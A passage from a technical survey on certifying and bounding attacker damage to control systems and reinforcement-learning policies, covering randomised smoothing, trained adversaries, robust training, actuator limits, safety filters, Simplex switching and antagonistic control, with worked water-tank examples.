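Randomised smoothing gives such a guarantee without knowledge of the plant's equations. The operator adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before the policy receives it. In the simulator, this noisy policy meets some target, such as keeping the tank from overflowing throughout a run, with probability p.

Suppose first that the policy takes only one reading. An attacker who shifts it by B moves the whole bell curve of values that the policy might see. Some of those values lead to success, and together they had probability p before the shift. The attacker gains most if success occupies everything below a cutoff, because a push towards the cutoff then turns the most successes into failures. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.) With p = 0.95 the cutoff is 1.645 standard deviations above the centre. A shift of B = σ leaves it only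 0.645 above the centre, and a normal variable stays below that with probability 0.74. In general,

P(success under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With B = 2σ the guarantee drops to 0.36.

In a real run the policy takes many readings, and the attacker can watch events before deciding how to spend the rest of the budget. B is now the total budget, the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2022) showed that the same formula still holds. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes the proof as converting any adaptive attacker into one who spends the whole budget on the first reading.

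The formula contains only p, B and σ, so it has to hold for every plant with the same success rate, including one whose outcome depends entirely on the first reading. Because the defender doesn't use the plant's equations, the bound ignores the plant's ability to recover, even for a tank, where the effect of one false reading wears off within a few steps.

CROP, a framework by Fan Wu and co-authors (also 2022), certifies individual decisions as well. It applies to policies that choose from a short list of commands by estimating the future reward of each. CROP averages these estimates over the noise and computes how far the reading must move before the second-best command could overtake the best. If the averaged estimates, scaled from 0 to 1, are 0.8 and 0.6, the choice is guaranteed to stay the same for any shift up to 0.29σ. If the attacker is allowed a larger shift, CROP can follow each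 command the attacker might induce and take the lowest total reward. This gives a lower bound on total reward against an attacker whose limit resets at every step, but the number of branches can double with each decision the attacker might change.

### What the noise certificate covers

The guarantee applies to the policy with noise added, so an operator who removes the noise after certification is running a different controller from the one certified. The noise also lowers performance. Suppose doubling σ reduces p from 0.95 to 0.80. The guarantee then falls from 0.74 to 0.63 against an attacker whose budget equals the original σ, but rises from 0.36 to 0.44 against one with twice that budget. The operator therefore has to choose the noise level for a particular attacker budget.

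The defender also has to estimate p from a finite number of runs. If all of 1,000 runs succeed, the defender can claim with 99% confidence only that p is at least 0.9954. The guaranteed success probability against B = 3σ is then only 0.35. With 100,000 successful runs it rises to 0.82, but at B = 4σ it is still below one half. Running a hundred times more simulations increases the largest B for which a given success probability can be guaranteed by only about 1.3σ.

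A total budget suits brief attacks but is a poor fit for persistent falsification. The undetected attack on the tank with an alarm ends with a false shift of 1.2 cm at every step, and its total size over 100 steps is about 11 cm. With p = 0.95, a guarantee of even one half would require noise with a standard deviation of nearly 7 cm, but the tank overflows at 1.5 cm.

The certificate also does not limit any physical quantity. A guarantee of 0.74 allows failure in 26% of runs, and in those runs the tank level might exceed its limit by a millimetre or flood the building. The trajectory certificates from verifiers bound the size of the deviation, which an engineer needs to know to design a wall or a relief valve.

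### Certificates for a cautious operator

Expected reward treats a steady policy and an erratic one alike if their averages match. Li, Panda and Xiang certify a different quantity, the exponential utility

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)],

where X is the total reward and β is negative. A policy that always earns 10 scores 10. One that earns 0 or 20 with equal chance has the same average, but at β = −0.2 it scores only 3.4. For small β the utility is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance.

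To bound this under attack, they replace the permitted attacks with a larger set that is easier to search: every probability distribution over runs that lies within a certain distance of normal running. If the budget ε limits the sum of the absolute shifts, the distance is the total variation distance, and it is at most

2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1.

The resulting optimisation has a dual with only two unknowns, however complex the plant. The program fits them on a small sample of runs, then evaluates the bound on a larger sample and subtracts a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence.

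The larger set can weaken the guarantee. With ε = σ the distance is 0.38, so a success rate of 0.95 is guaranteed only to stay at or above 0.57, while the smoothing formula guarantees 0.74. For budgets based on squared shifts, the paper uses a different distance, which earlier work had proved tight.

The experiments used simulated moon landings, a pole balanced on a cart, and a machine that wears out and needs maintenance, with noise of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified rewards than policies trained on the average alone, especially against larger budgets. In the moon landings, the certified reward improved as training became more cautious, with β going from −0.3 to −0.7, but fell at −0.8. The maintenance problem suggests why. A cautious policy repairs the machine early, at a cost of 2, to avoid a forced repair at 5, so it is more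 likely to order the repair even when a false reading makes the machine look healthier than it is. But an overcautious policy wastes money on needless repairs.

The moon-landing budgets ran up to 1, or 20 times the noise. At five times the noise the total variation distance is already 0.988, so an attacker in the enlarged set can move nearly all the probability onto the worst outcomes, and little can be guaranteed over most of that range. The proof also assumes that the attacker falsifies only the first observation. Li, Panda and Xiang justify this by noting that an early falsehood affects everything after it, but they do not prove that a persistent attacker could do no more damage.

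### A bound from the policy's smoothness

A defender who would rather not add noise can ask how sharply the policy reacts to its input. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, prove that an attacker can reduce the expected total reward by at most

2α(R + γM)/(1 − γ).

Here α is the largest change in the policy's command probabilities that a permitted false state can cause, R is the largest reward per step, and M is the largest expected total reward. None of these requires the plant's equations.

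The bound is usually too loose to help. Suppose the reward per step lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so that M is at most 100. The formula then allows a loss of up to 20,000α. No policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if α is below 0.005, meaning that false readings barely affect the policy. For a deterministic policy, any change of command, however slight, makes α equal to 1.

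### Training an attacker

The equation for V describes a decision problem with the attacker as the decision-maker. In Russo and Proutiere's formulation, the attacker observes the plant's state, chooses the false state, and receives the negative of the policy's reward. The fixed policy is part of the attacker's environment. Any algorithm that trains controllers can therefore train attackers, and the attacker needs neither the policy's coefficients nor the plant's equations. Changing the attacker's reward changes its goal, for example to wasting energy, causing oscillations or driving the plant into a forbidden state.

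Earlier attacks used the network's gradients to find the false reading that would most disrupt the policy at the present step, ignoring where the plant would go next. But a false reading that does no harm now may lead the plant to a state from which it cannot recover. In a small test on a 6 × 6 grid, an agent tried to reach either of two corners while the attacker misreported its position by up to one square. An attack planned with later steps in mind trapped the agent forever from 27 of the 34 other squares. One gradient attack did so from 10 squares and another from 26.

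On larger problems nobody can compute the planned attack exactly, so it was trained instead. The table shows the average reward lost at ε = 0.05 by the policy each attacker trained against.

| Task | Policy | Gradient attack | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill, few commands | no memory | 14.5% | 49.9% |
| Same | with memory | 8.2% | 16.8% |
| Pole on a cart | no memory | 6.3% | 16.5% |
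| Same | with memory | 4.7% | 13.8% |
| Car climbing a hill, continuous command | no memory | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| Moon landing, continuous command | no memory | gain of 0.4% | 17.9% |

A tester who tried only the gradient attack on the moon lander would have concluded that false readings did no harm. Policies with memory lost less than policies without it in both tasks where Russo and Proutiere compared them. Under attack, one reading no longer identifies the plant's state, and a policy that remembers earlier readings has more information about that state.

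### Attacks on the commands

An attacker on the actuator side adds a small error to each command. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, by Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), measures how much the attacker's planning matters when the size of the error stays the same. The weakest attacker adds random errors. A better one picks the error that minimises the expected future reward, but calculates that reward as if the attack would stop after the present step. The strongest uses

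Q(s, u) = r(s, u) + γ E [min over δ of Q(s′, u′ + δ)],

which assumes that the attacker will go on choosing the most harmful error δ at every later step. Nie and colleagues prove that repeating this calculation leads to the value under the true worst attack. With a neural network for Q and a gradient search for δ, as in their experiments, it gives only an approximation.

The experiments used simulated walking robots. The table lists the total reward of policies trained with a standard method and of policies trained with the formula above.

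| Robot | Standard: no attack | Standard: random errors | Standard: assumes attack stops | Standard: assumes attack continues | Robust: no attack | Robust: assumes attack continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 | 5,447 | 3,435 | 719 | 6,228 | 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 | 3,925 | 1,938 | 740 | 4,725 | 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 | 2,145 | 1,110 | 621 | 3,618 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 | 8,985 | 5,984 | 2,941 | 12,088 | 3,228 |

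Random errors reduced the standard Ant policy's reward by 2%, while the strongest attacker reduced it by 87%. As with the constant push on the tank, well-chosen errors did far more damage than random ones, but for Ant nobody could have guessed the right pattern by hand.

Robust training helped everywhere, though unevenly. It quadrupled the Ant's reward under the strongest attack. HalfCheetah's reward under that attack rose only 10%, while its normal reward rose by more than that, so the attack cut a larger share of its reward than it did with the standard policy.

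### Why survival proves little

Training an attacker can fail for reasons unrelated to the policy's strength, such as slow learning, an unlucky starting point or exploring the wrong states. In Russo and Proutiere's hill-climbing experiment, the average reward was −103 without an attack and −163 under one of the attacks they call optimal. When they let the attacker explore along the policy's gradients, the average reward fell to −174, so the first attacker had missed some of the possible damage.

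Andam and colleagues measured how much the result depends on the attacker's settings. For each policy they trained 2,328 attackers by three methods, whereas earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. They picked the strongest 5% of settings against each of six defences and found little overlap between these groups. Settings that break one policy often fail against another, so a policy can look safe against a standard set of attackers merely because nobody tuned the attack for it.

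The damage found in simulation can depend heavily on the method used to search for attackers. One Walker2d policy scored a reward of 5,781 in normal running and 4,701 under the worst attacker found by one method, a loss of 19%. Another method found an attacker that reduced the reward to 1,624, a loss of 72%. On a different Walker2d policy, the first method found the more damaging attacker.

Averages over attackers also hide the worst cases. In one comparison of five agents, an agent that failed catastrophically against some attackers had the best mean and median scores over all of them. Andam and colleagues recommend using the minimum, or the average over the worst few per cent of attackers. However, the score they report for each attacker is the average of the middle half of 1,000 episodes, which discards the worst quarter of runs.

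Testing six defences on one robot at this scale took about 8,300 processor-hours, or nearly a year on a single core, even though these robots have small networks and fast simulators. For one of the three methods, against one of the defences, Andam and colleagues also tried random searches that took less computation, over up to 56 settings. These found attacks nearly as strong as the strongest from the full grid, but none stronger. This is some evidence that the grid was thorough for that method, but not for the other two or for methods that nobody has tried.

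### What adversarial training buys

The direct way to harden a policy is to alternate between training an attacker against it and updating the policy on runs under that attacker. Every round needs extra simulation. Alternatively, the program can penalise the policy whenever a permitted false reading would change its commands much, which needs no second agent. Andam and colleagues' method, Advis, reuses ordinary training runs. It computes how much less likely a worst-case version of the policy would have been to issue each command, then reweights the rewards to estimate the total reward under attack.

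The table gives the reward without an attack and then the reward under the most damaging attacker found. All the policies had some form of robust training.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating, attacker picks false readings | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| Alternating, attacker picks target commands | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
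| Penalty for changed commands | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

Robust training can evidently remove most of the damage from the attacks that anyone has found, but success on one plant is weak evidence of success on another. The penalty method kept 77% of its reward on HalfCheetah and 7% on Walker2d. In tests by its own developers, Advis did best on all three robots, though on Hopper it gave up about a quarter of the normal reward to do so. On Walker2d its advantage held only against the very strongest attackers, and the penalty method did better when results were averaged over more than the worst 2%.

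Training against a strong attacker can also produce a policy that performs poorly. In Nie and colleagues' tests, an older method that trains the policy alongside an attacker scored 705 on the Ant task with no attack, while standard training scored 5,548. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trace such failures to attacks of fixed strength. In their example, a robot that has to cross a narrow bridge can recover from a heavily falsified reading in open ground, but the same attack on the bridge makes the task impossible, so the policy learns nothing. If the attack is made weak enough for the bridge, the policy learns little from it elsewhere.

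They therefore adjust the strength of the training attack to each state, so that the best possible policy can always recover at least a fraction α of the gap between the worst-case and the normal reward. If a state is worth 100 normally and 20 under the worst attack, α = 0.3 means that a reward of at least 44 must remain achievable under the training attack. They report that policies trained with intermediate values of α coped with a wide range of attack strengths and kept their normal performance.

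Weakening the training attacker in the states where the plant is most vulnerable makes sense when teaching a policy, but it gives weak evidence of safety because a real attacker would not hold back there. Whichever method the defender uses, it produces a better policy without a certificate. The defender still has to prove a bound for the finished network or keep searching for attacks.

### How far apart are the bounds and the attacks?

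Reward certificates and trained attackers seldom bound the same worst case from opposite sides. Andam and colleagues allow the attacker to shift each of HalfCheetah's 17 inputs by 0.15 at every one of 1,000 steps, which is a total budget of about 20 in the smoothing formula. For the formula to guarantee a probability of even one half under that attack, a policy with p = 0.95 would need noise roughly 80 times as large as each shift. That much noise would also make the policy a different controller from the one under attack.

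*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) presents both a proof and an attack for jammed signals. The attacker blocks commands on their way to the plant, and the actuator keeps applying the last command it received. Damage here means a crash, in which the plant leaves its safe region. The proof gives a lower bound on the number of control steps the attacker must block to cause a crash.

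The unstable tank from earlier shows the idea. Its deviation grows by 10% per step without control. From 0.1 cm, with the valve in its neutral position, the deviation needs at least 29 steps to reach 1.5 cm, so no shorter block can cause an overflow. For a plant with several states, Haroon and colleagues measure the distance from the set point by V = xᵀPx and let G be the largest factor by which √V can grow in one step without control. A crash then requires at least

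log(V_crit/V₀) / (2 log G)

blocked steps, where V₀ is the starting value and V_crit is the lowest value at which the plant can leave its safe region. This calculation needs linearised plant equations as well as a simulator. The table compares the floor with attacks on a classical linear controller.

| Plant | Proved floor (steps) | Single block that crashes at least 95% of runs | Trained attacker, average | Trained attacker, 95th percentile |
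|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 9 | 30 | 23 | 34 |
| Pole on a cart | 3 | 30 | 22 | 35 |
| Planar quadrotor | 5 | more than 80 | 19 | 31 |

The single block needed at least 3.3 times as many steps as the floor, and more than 16 times as many on the quadrotor. Part of that gap comes from how the two numbers are defined. The floor applies to the fewest steps that could cause a crash, in the worst direction and with any timing. The measured figure is the number of steps that caused a crash in 95% of runs from random starting states. A like-for-like comparison would use the fewest steps that crashed any run from the starting state in the proof.

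On the quadrotor, much of the gap came from a weak attack. The trained attacker split its jamming into separate bursts and needed 31 steps at the 95th percentile. A rule that jammed whenever the next step looked harmful crashed only 58% of quadrotor runs, while the trained attacker crashed them all. On the other two plants, training found no attack that needed fewer steps than one long block of jamming.

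The floor can be too high for two reasons. First, V₀ is an average over starting states, so a run that starts further out can crash sooner. A pendulum whose V starts at four times the average has a floor of 5 steps instead of 9. Second, the proof assumes that the held command is the neutral one. Suppose the unstable tank is at 0.1 cm when jamming starts and the valve holds its last correction, −0.06. The level then overshoots downwards and is 1.5 cm below its set point after 16 steps, although the floor is 29. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge this effect and rely on the gap in their experiments to make up for it.

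The experiments also included attacks on nine learned controllers, three per plant, that save bandwidth by choosing when to send the next command. The trained attacker crashed all nine in every run. On the cart, it needed an average of 8 to 14 blocked steps, depending on the controller, compared with 22 for the classical controller. However, the learned controller that crashed after an average of 8 also crashed in 31% of runs without an attack. The floor of 3 steps applies to these controllers only if every command they send reduces V at a guaranteed rate, which the experiments did not establish.

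## Can damage be limited without trusting the controller at all?

A defender who can't certify a neural network, or who fears that an attacker will replace it, can assume that the attacker already chooses every command the controller sends. A bound proved on that assumption holds for any policy, however it was trained. The captured dispatcher described earlier could black out the whole town only because nothing restricted its commands. The bound becomes useful once some trusted part of the plant restricts the controller's commands.

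The simplest restriction is the actuator's range. In the tank with an alarm, the level follows x⁺ = 0.9x + u. If the valve can deliver at most 0.4 in either direction, each step removes a tenth of the deviation and adds at most 0.4, so the deviation never exceeds 0.4/0.1 = 4 cm. This bound is five times the 0.8 cm that a stealthy sensor attack can cause under the tank's linear controller, but it holds without an alarm, an estimator or any knowledge of the policy.

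Halving the valve's range halves the bound to 2 cm, but it also halves the largest steady disturbance the valve can cancel, from 0.4 to 0.2 per step. If the tank overflows at 1.5 cm, the valve's limit has to be 0.15 per step. If there are also disturbances of up to 0.1 per step, the limit has to fall to 0.05, because a captured controller can push in the same direction as the disturbance. A working controller could then cancel only half of the largest disturbance.

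### Choosing the actuator limits

Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, extend this calculation to linear plants with many states and actuators. They use the ellipsoid method described earlier, with the actuator limits in place of the alarm threshold. The condition on V = xᵀPx is now

V⁺ ≤ aV + (1 − a) Σ uᵢ²/γᵢ,

where a is between 0 and 1 and γᵢ is the square of actuator i's limit. Each term in the sum is at most 1, so with m actuators V never exceeds m. For the tank, P = 1/16 and a = 0.9 give the same 4 cm as before. False sensor readings can affect the plant only by changing the commands, so the bound covers sensor attacks too.

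They then solve the reverse problem. The defender marks off the dangerous states with flat boundaries, and they use a semidefinite program to find the largest limits that keep the ellipsoid from crossing any of them. The table shows the results for a plant with two states and two actuators.

| Dangerous regions to avoid | Limit on actuator 1 | Limit on actuator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (physical limits) | 2.83 | 3.16 |
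| One | 2.75 | 2.27 |
| Two | 1.33 | 0.87 |

Avoiding one region barely reduces actuator 1's range, but avoiding both leaves each actuator with less than half of its physical range. The ellipsoid accounts for little of this reduction, since the states spread over most of the ellipse in 10,000 simulated runs under similar limits.

The larger example is a platoon of three vehicles travelling at 60 km/h, one metre apart. Each vehicle keeps its distance with its own radar, and a second controller adds corrections based on data from a wireless network. With these corrections limited to about 1 m/s², an attack on the network made two vehicles collide in simulation. The program calculated that limits of 0.17 to 0.22 m/s² rule out a collision under any attack on the networked controller, but the platoon then takes longer to settle at the desired speed.

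This guarantee has to depend on trusting the radar controllers. Without them, a constant difference in speed would keep changing the gap between two vehicles, so even a tiny limit on acceleration would not bound the damage. Kafash and colleagues point out that the reachable set is always unbounded if the plant is unstable on its own. The tank with x⁺ = 1.1x + u overflows even if a captured controller just stops sending commands.

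Later work also chooses which actuators to use. *Enhancing Vehicle Platooning Safety via Control Node Placement and Sizing* (2025) chooses the limits together with which vehicles in a platoon to control when only a few can be controlled. This is much harder than choosing limits alone, because selecting actuators is already NP-hard (no known method solves all large cases efficiently) and the best limits depend on the selection.

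A fixed limit treats a brief correction and a sustained push alike, although the sustained push does the damage. Escudero, Murguia and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering*, replace the fixed limit with a filter between the network and the actuators whose output depends on past commands as well as the current one. They compute the filter's coefficients with a series of convex programs that keep the plant's long-run states inside a safe ellipsoid and cap the difference between the original and filtered commands.

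A filter for the stable tank could keep a running average s of past commands, with s⁺ = 0.6s + 0.4u, and send u − 0.75s to the valve. If the tank starts at its set point, the level is always 2.5s, so the filter in effect subtracts 0.3x without measuring x. The level then follows x⁺ = 0.6x + u, and commands of up to 0.4 move it by at most 0.4/0.4 = 1 cm. A fixed limit would have to be 0.1 to give the same bound. The filter passes a sudden command of 0.4 in full and reduces it to 0.1 only if it persists. (The valve must be able to deliver 0.7, which the filter can request when a command reverses.)

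Neither method can cancel a steady disturbance above 0.1 while keeping the 1 cm bound, because any constant flow into the tank eventually moves the level by ten times as much. To do better, the trusted component has to measure the plant.

### Filters that check the state

A safety filter looks at the present state and the proposed command, predicts the next state with the plant model, and lets the command through only if the next state is safe. Otherwise it substitutes a safe command, usually the closest one. For the tank that overflows at 1.5 cm, the test is

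|0.9x + u| ≤ 1.5.

When the level is at 1.5 cm, the filter allows at most 0.15 upwards. When the level is within 1.22 cm of the set point, the filter allows the valve's full range of 0.4. A fixed limit would have to be 0.15 at all times to guarantee the same 1.5 cm bound.

On most plants, it is not enough to check that the next state is undamaged. Suppose the unstable tank, x⁺ = 1.1x + u, has the same valve and overflows at 5 cm. At 4.5 cm, the level would rise by 0.45 cm in the next step and the valve can remove only 0.4 cm, so the tank overflows eight steps later whatever the command. The filter must therefore keep the level within 4 cm, where the valve can still hold it. These levels form an invariant safe set, meaning that from every state in the set, at least one available command keeps the next state in it, whatever the disturbance. The filter works on the unstable tank, where a fixed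 limit could not, because it can order the valve to push the level back down.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest such set by solving a game between the filter and the disturbance. Let h(x) be the distance from state x to danger, negative if the state is dangerous. Let M(x) be the smallest distance that the plant will ever reach from x if the filter plays as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible. Then

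M(x) = min{ h(x), maxᵤ min_w M(f(x, u, w)) }.

A program starts with M = h and applies the formula until M stops changing. The states where M is not negative form the safe set. For the unstable tank, M(4) is 1, and M is negative at every higher level. In continuous time the formula becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation, which gives the method its name. The game leaves out the policy because the filter can overrule it, so the result holds for every policy. If the attacker can also alter commands after they leave the filter, the opponent's move includes those alterations as well as w.

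The drawback is that the grid on which the program stores M grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, a plant with four state variables needs 10⁸ grid points, one with six needs 10¹², and a quadrotor with twelve needs 10²⁴. Engineers therefore split large plants into smaller ones or use a smaller invariant set with a simple shape, such as an ellipsoid. The smaller set is still safe, but the filter intervenes more often than necessary.

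### Certifying defence in a finite game

The calculation is exact when the system has finitely many states and moves. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) uses it to decide whether a computer network can be defended at all. The attacker and defender take turns. The program starts with the set of positions that already break the safety rule. It then adds every position where the attacker has at least one move into the set, and every position where all the defender's moves lead into it, and repeats this until there are no more to add. The positions outside the set form the winning region, from which the defender can keep the rule forever. The list of moves that stay in this region is called a shield, a safety filter in table form.

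Solving the game proves either that a defence exists or that none does. In a finite game of this kind, exactly one side has a winning strategy from each position, so if the starting position lies outside the defender's winning region, no defence exists. Neither a trained attacker nor a failed search for a controller can prove that no defence exists.

The example has five hosts, each in one of five conditions. The defender must keep at least three hosts active and never have both critical ones compromised or destroyed, and the attacker may use a destructive action at most twice. Together with whose turn it is and a record of the two rules, this makes 150,000 positions. The defender's rule is already broken in 100,000 of them, and the attacker can force a violation from another 26,270. The defender can win from the remaining 23,730, which include the starting position. The defender can also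 win from the start in four variants, including one with no limit on the attacker's destructive actions.

Hsain and Almuhammadi then trained attackers and defenders against each other inside the winning region. An average of 22.7% of hosts stayed clean in a variant where nearly all the hosts were connected to each other, compared with 80.7% in a variant that removed one shortcut from the original network. Both variants had the same certificate, and their winning regions differed by only 548 positions. The percentages come from learned play and are not bounds, but the difference is large enough to matter to anyone who relies on the certificate alone. The same problem arises in a physical plant, where a captured controller behind the tank's filter can't make the tank overflow but can hold the level at 1.5 cm indefinitely and ruin whatever the tank supplies.

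The method assumes every move has only one possible result and both sides see the true position, so it does not cover false readings. It also scales badly, because each extra host multiplies the number of positions by five, and ten hosts would need about 470 million. To use it on a physical plant, the defender would have to divide the continuous states into cells and allow for every state in each cell.

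### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and co-workers developed in the 1990s, switches the whole plant to another controller, whereas a safety filter edits individual commands. An untrusted controller runs the plant in normal service, and a trusted switch hands control to a simple, verified controller before the plant leaves the region from which that controller can recover. On the tank that overflows at 1.5 cm, the switch can ignore the commands and act when the level passes 1.22 cm, because one more step of any command from below that level is still safe. The learned controller keeps its performance near the set point, and the defender has to certify only the simple controller and the switch.

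*A Data-Driven Approach To Preserve Safety and Reference Tracking* (2024) applies a similar idea to attacks on the network. An emergency controller at the plant takes over if a received command exceeds the actuator limits or could, under some disturbance, move the plant outside the permitted set. Before the plant runs, the designer computes a chain of nested sets around a safe operating region. From anywhere in each set, some permitted command moves the plant into the next set inward, whatever the disturbance. The emergency controller applies these commands in turn, so a plant that starts in the fifth set returns to the safe region within five steps, even if the attack on the commands continues.

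Both designs assume that the attacker can't reach the trusted part. If everything runs on one computer, an intruder who takes over the operating system can disable the switch along with the controller. In 2018, Fardin Abdi and co-authors proposed restarting the computer regularly from a read-only copy of its software. After each restart, the clean software runs for a short time with its outside connections closed. It brings the plant to a safe state if necessary, then sets the next restart on a separate hardware timer that an intruder can't stop. The interval is short enough that even an attacker who takes over immediately and sends the worst commands can't break the plant before the next restart is complete.

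In the tank example, the timer setting depends on how fast the level can rise. From the set point, with the valve fully open, the level after n steps is 4(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is 1.38 cm after four steps and 1.64 cm after five, so the safe period is four steps. If a restart takes one step, during which the valve keeps its last command, the timer has to go off after three. From 1 cm the tank could overflow in two steps, so the clean software must lower the level before it opens the connections. Halving the valve's range extends the safe period to 13 steps. Restarts are practical for slow plants such as tanks and buildings, where a computer can reboot many times before anything breaks, but not for a plasma controller that issues commands every 250 microseconds.

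A secondary controller protects the plant continuously, without a switch. It runs next to the plant on sensors that the attacker can't reach, and its command is added to the network controller's. Anand and colleagues consider it unwise to stabilise an unstable plant over a network, and recommend this arrangement for such plants. If a trusted circuit adds −0.6x to the unstable tank's valve, the level follows x⁺ = 0.5x + u. An attacker who captures the network controller, whose command is limited to 0.4, can then move the level by at most 0.8 cm. But the circuit can't distinguish an attack from a legitimate change of set point, so the operator can't move the level by more than 0.8 cm either.

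Lin and Chong (2025), in *Secondary Safety Control for Systems with Sector Bounded Nonlinearities*, extend the design to plants in which each nonlinear term lies between two straight lines through zero, as the output of the two-neuron network did. They then look for a subset of the safe states that the plant cannot leave despite attacks on all the other sensors and actuators.

### When the filter reads false measurements

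A safety filter needs an accurate estimate of the state, which an attacker can corrupt by falsifying the sensors. In the stable tank, the alarm keeps the estimation error e within 1 cm for every policy, provided the estimator is placed with the filter and receives the command that the valve carries out. This placement also defeats the covert attack described earlier if the attacker enters the loop before the filter, because altered commands then reach the estimator as well as the tank.

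An error of 1 cm is still enough to defeat the filter. Testing the estimate guarantees only that |0.9x̂ + u| ≤ 1.5. The true next level is 0.9x̂ + u + 0.9e, which can be as high as 2.4 cm. An attacker who has taken over the controller and falsifies the sensor can bring the tank as close to this level as they like without raising an alarm. By then the tank has already overflowed, but the filter still approves every command because the estimate is only 1.4 cm.

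The remedy is to subtract the largest possible effect of the error from the limit:

|0.9x̂ + u| ≤ 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6.

The level then stays within 1.5 cm under every stealthy attack, but the filter allows the valve's full range only while the estimate is within 0.22 cm of the set point, instead of 1.22 cm. A tank that overflows at less than 0.9 cm has no room for this margin. The defender can reduce the margin with a protected sensor or with a tighter alarm, which causes more false alarms.

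The margin covers the time before an alarm. After the alarm, the filter can no longer rely on the estimate and needs a fallback that does not use the suspect sensor. On the stable tank, it can set the valve to neutral and the level returns by itself. The unstable tank has no such fallback without another sensor. The command filter of Escudero and colleagues avoids the problem because it uses no measurements, which is also why it needs a stable plant.

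Anand and colleagues describe a monitor that checks the controller's commands. It uses an ellipsoid that contains every command consistent with a safe plant and a silent alarm, and treats the plant as safe if the controller's command lies inside. That inference is doubtful because the ellipsoid is larger than the set it encloses, so a command inside it could still be unsafe. A command outside the ellipsoid is certainly suspicious.

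### Searching for the worst commands

Computing the most damage that the permitted commands can do is hard. Lipp and Boyd (2016), in *Antagonistic control*, study this problem for linear plants with a convex cost, such as the sum of squared deviations. Minimising this cost, as the usual controller does, is easy, but an attacker maximises it, and a search for the maximum of a convex function can get stuck at a local maximum. The worst attack lies at a corner of the permitted range, where each command is at its upper or lower limit. With m actuators and T steps there are 2^(mT) corners, and Lipp and Boyd note that even simple versions of the problem are NP-hard.

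Lipp and Boyd search for a damaging attack with the convex-concave procedure. It starts from some attack, replaces the cost with its tangent plane at that point, and maximises the plane, which is easy. A convex cost never lies below its tangent plane, so the new attack does at least as much damage as the old one. The procedure repeats these steps until the damage stops rising.

The search can stop at an extreme command that is not the worst one. For example, when the stable tank is at 0.2 cm with one step to go and the cost is squared deviation, the next level is 0.18 + u. The worst command, 0.4, takes it to 0.58. If the search starts at u = −0.3, the cost there rises as u becomes more negative, so the search ends at −0.4 with a deviation of only 0.22. Repeating the search from several starting points helps, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst damage.

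For an upper bound they use the S-procedure, which looks for a weighted sum of the constraints that proves a limit on the cost. In the tank example, the inequality

(0.18 + u)² ≤ 0.58² + 1.45(u² − 0.4²)

holds for every u, because the right-hand side minus the left is 0.45(u − 0.4)². The last term is never positive for permitted commands, so no permitted command takes the deviation beyond 0.58. Here the upper bound equals the worst case. On larger plants a semidefinite program finds the weights, and the bound may be loose.

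Their main example is an attack they call an ambush. On a randomly generated plant with four states and two inputs, the attacker must keep the cost below an alarm level of 0.1 until step 20, and then do as much damage as possible by step 26. The upper bound matched the damage from the attack found by the first search, which proves that no attack under these constraints could do more. This shows that the search can find the true worst case and that the upper bound can sometimes confirm it, but the example covers only one small linear plant.

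They also turn the calculation into a monitor that reports the shortest time in which an attacker could destroy the plant from its present state, which is the figure needed to set a restart timer. The search is unsuitable for setting the timer because it may miss a faster attack, whereas the S-procedure gives a time before which failure is impossible.

*A Constraints-aware Antagonistic Controller with Disturbance-adaptive Attacks* (Siyyal, Maestre and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a simulated quadrotor flown by model predictive control, a method that plans several steps ahead with a plant model. The attacker replaces the rotor commands and aims to break safety limits, even where another attack would produce a higher value of the cost function. It plans for the wind that would most hinder the attack, so the planned damage does not depend on favorable wind. In the simulation, roll and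 pitch reached 90 degrees although the attacker respected the motors' speed limits, so actuator limits alone did not protect this aircraft.

Siyyal and colleagues list every corner instead of searching by tangents. For four rotors, the number of command sequences grows from 4,096 for a plan of three steps to 1,048,576 for five and 268,435,456 for seven. They report average computing times of 1.6, 1.9 and 2.5 seconds on a laptop, which is hard to reconcile with a separate calculation for every sequence. Even a complete list would give the worst case only over the plan's horizon, which is 0.05 seconds for five steps of 0.01 seconds. A chain of such short plans may not produce the worst long attack. The simulation also assumes a linear model and an attacker who measures the full state. The crash it produces is a lower bound on the worst damage in that model, and they give no upper bound.

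## What happens to a bound when the plant model is wrong?

Most of the bounds so far rely on a plant model or, like smoothing certificates, on a simulator. Any error in the model or simulator carries over into the damage bound.

The tank with an alarm shows how much a small error can matter. Let k be the share of its deviation that the real tank keeps at each step. The estimator still assumes 0.9, so

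e⁺ = 0.9e + (k − 0.9)x − 0.5r,

x⁺ = (k − 0.4)x + 0.4e.

The estimation error e now depends on the level x, and therefore on the controller. The estimate itself is easier to follow, because x̂⁺ = 0.5x̂ + 0.5r does not contain the level at all. A silent alarm keeps the estimate within 0.2, so the command never exceeds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and a steady push of 0.08 moves the tank by at most

0.08/(1 − k).

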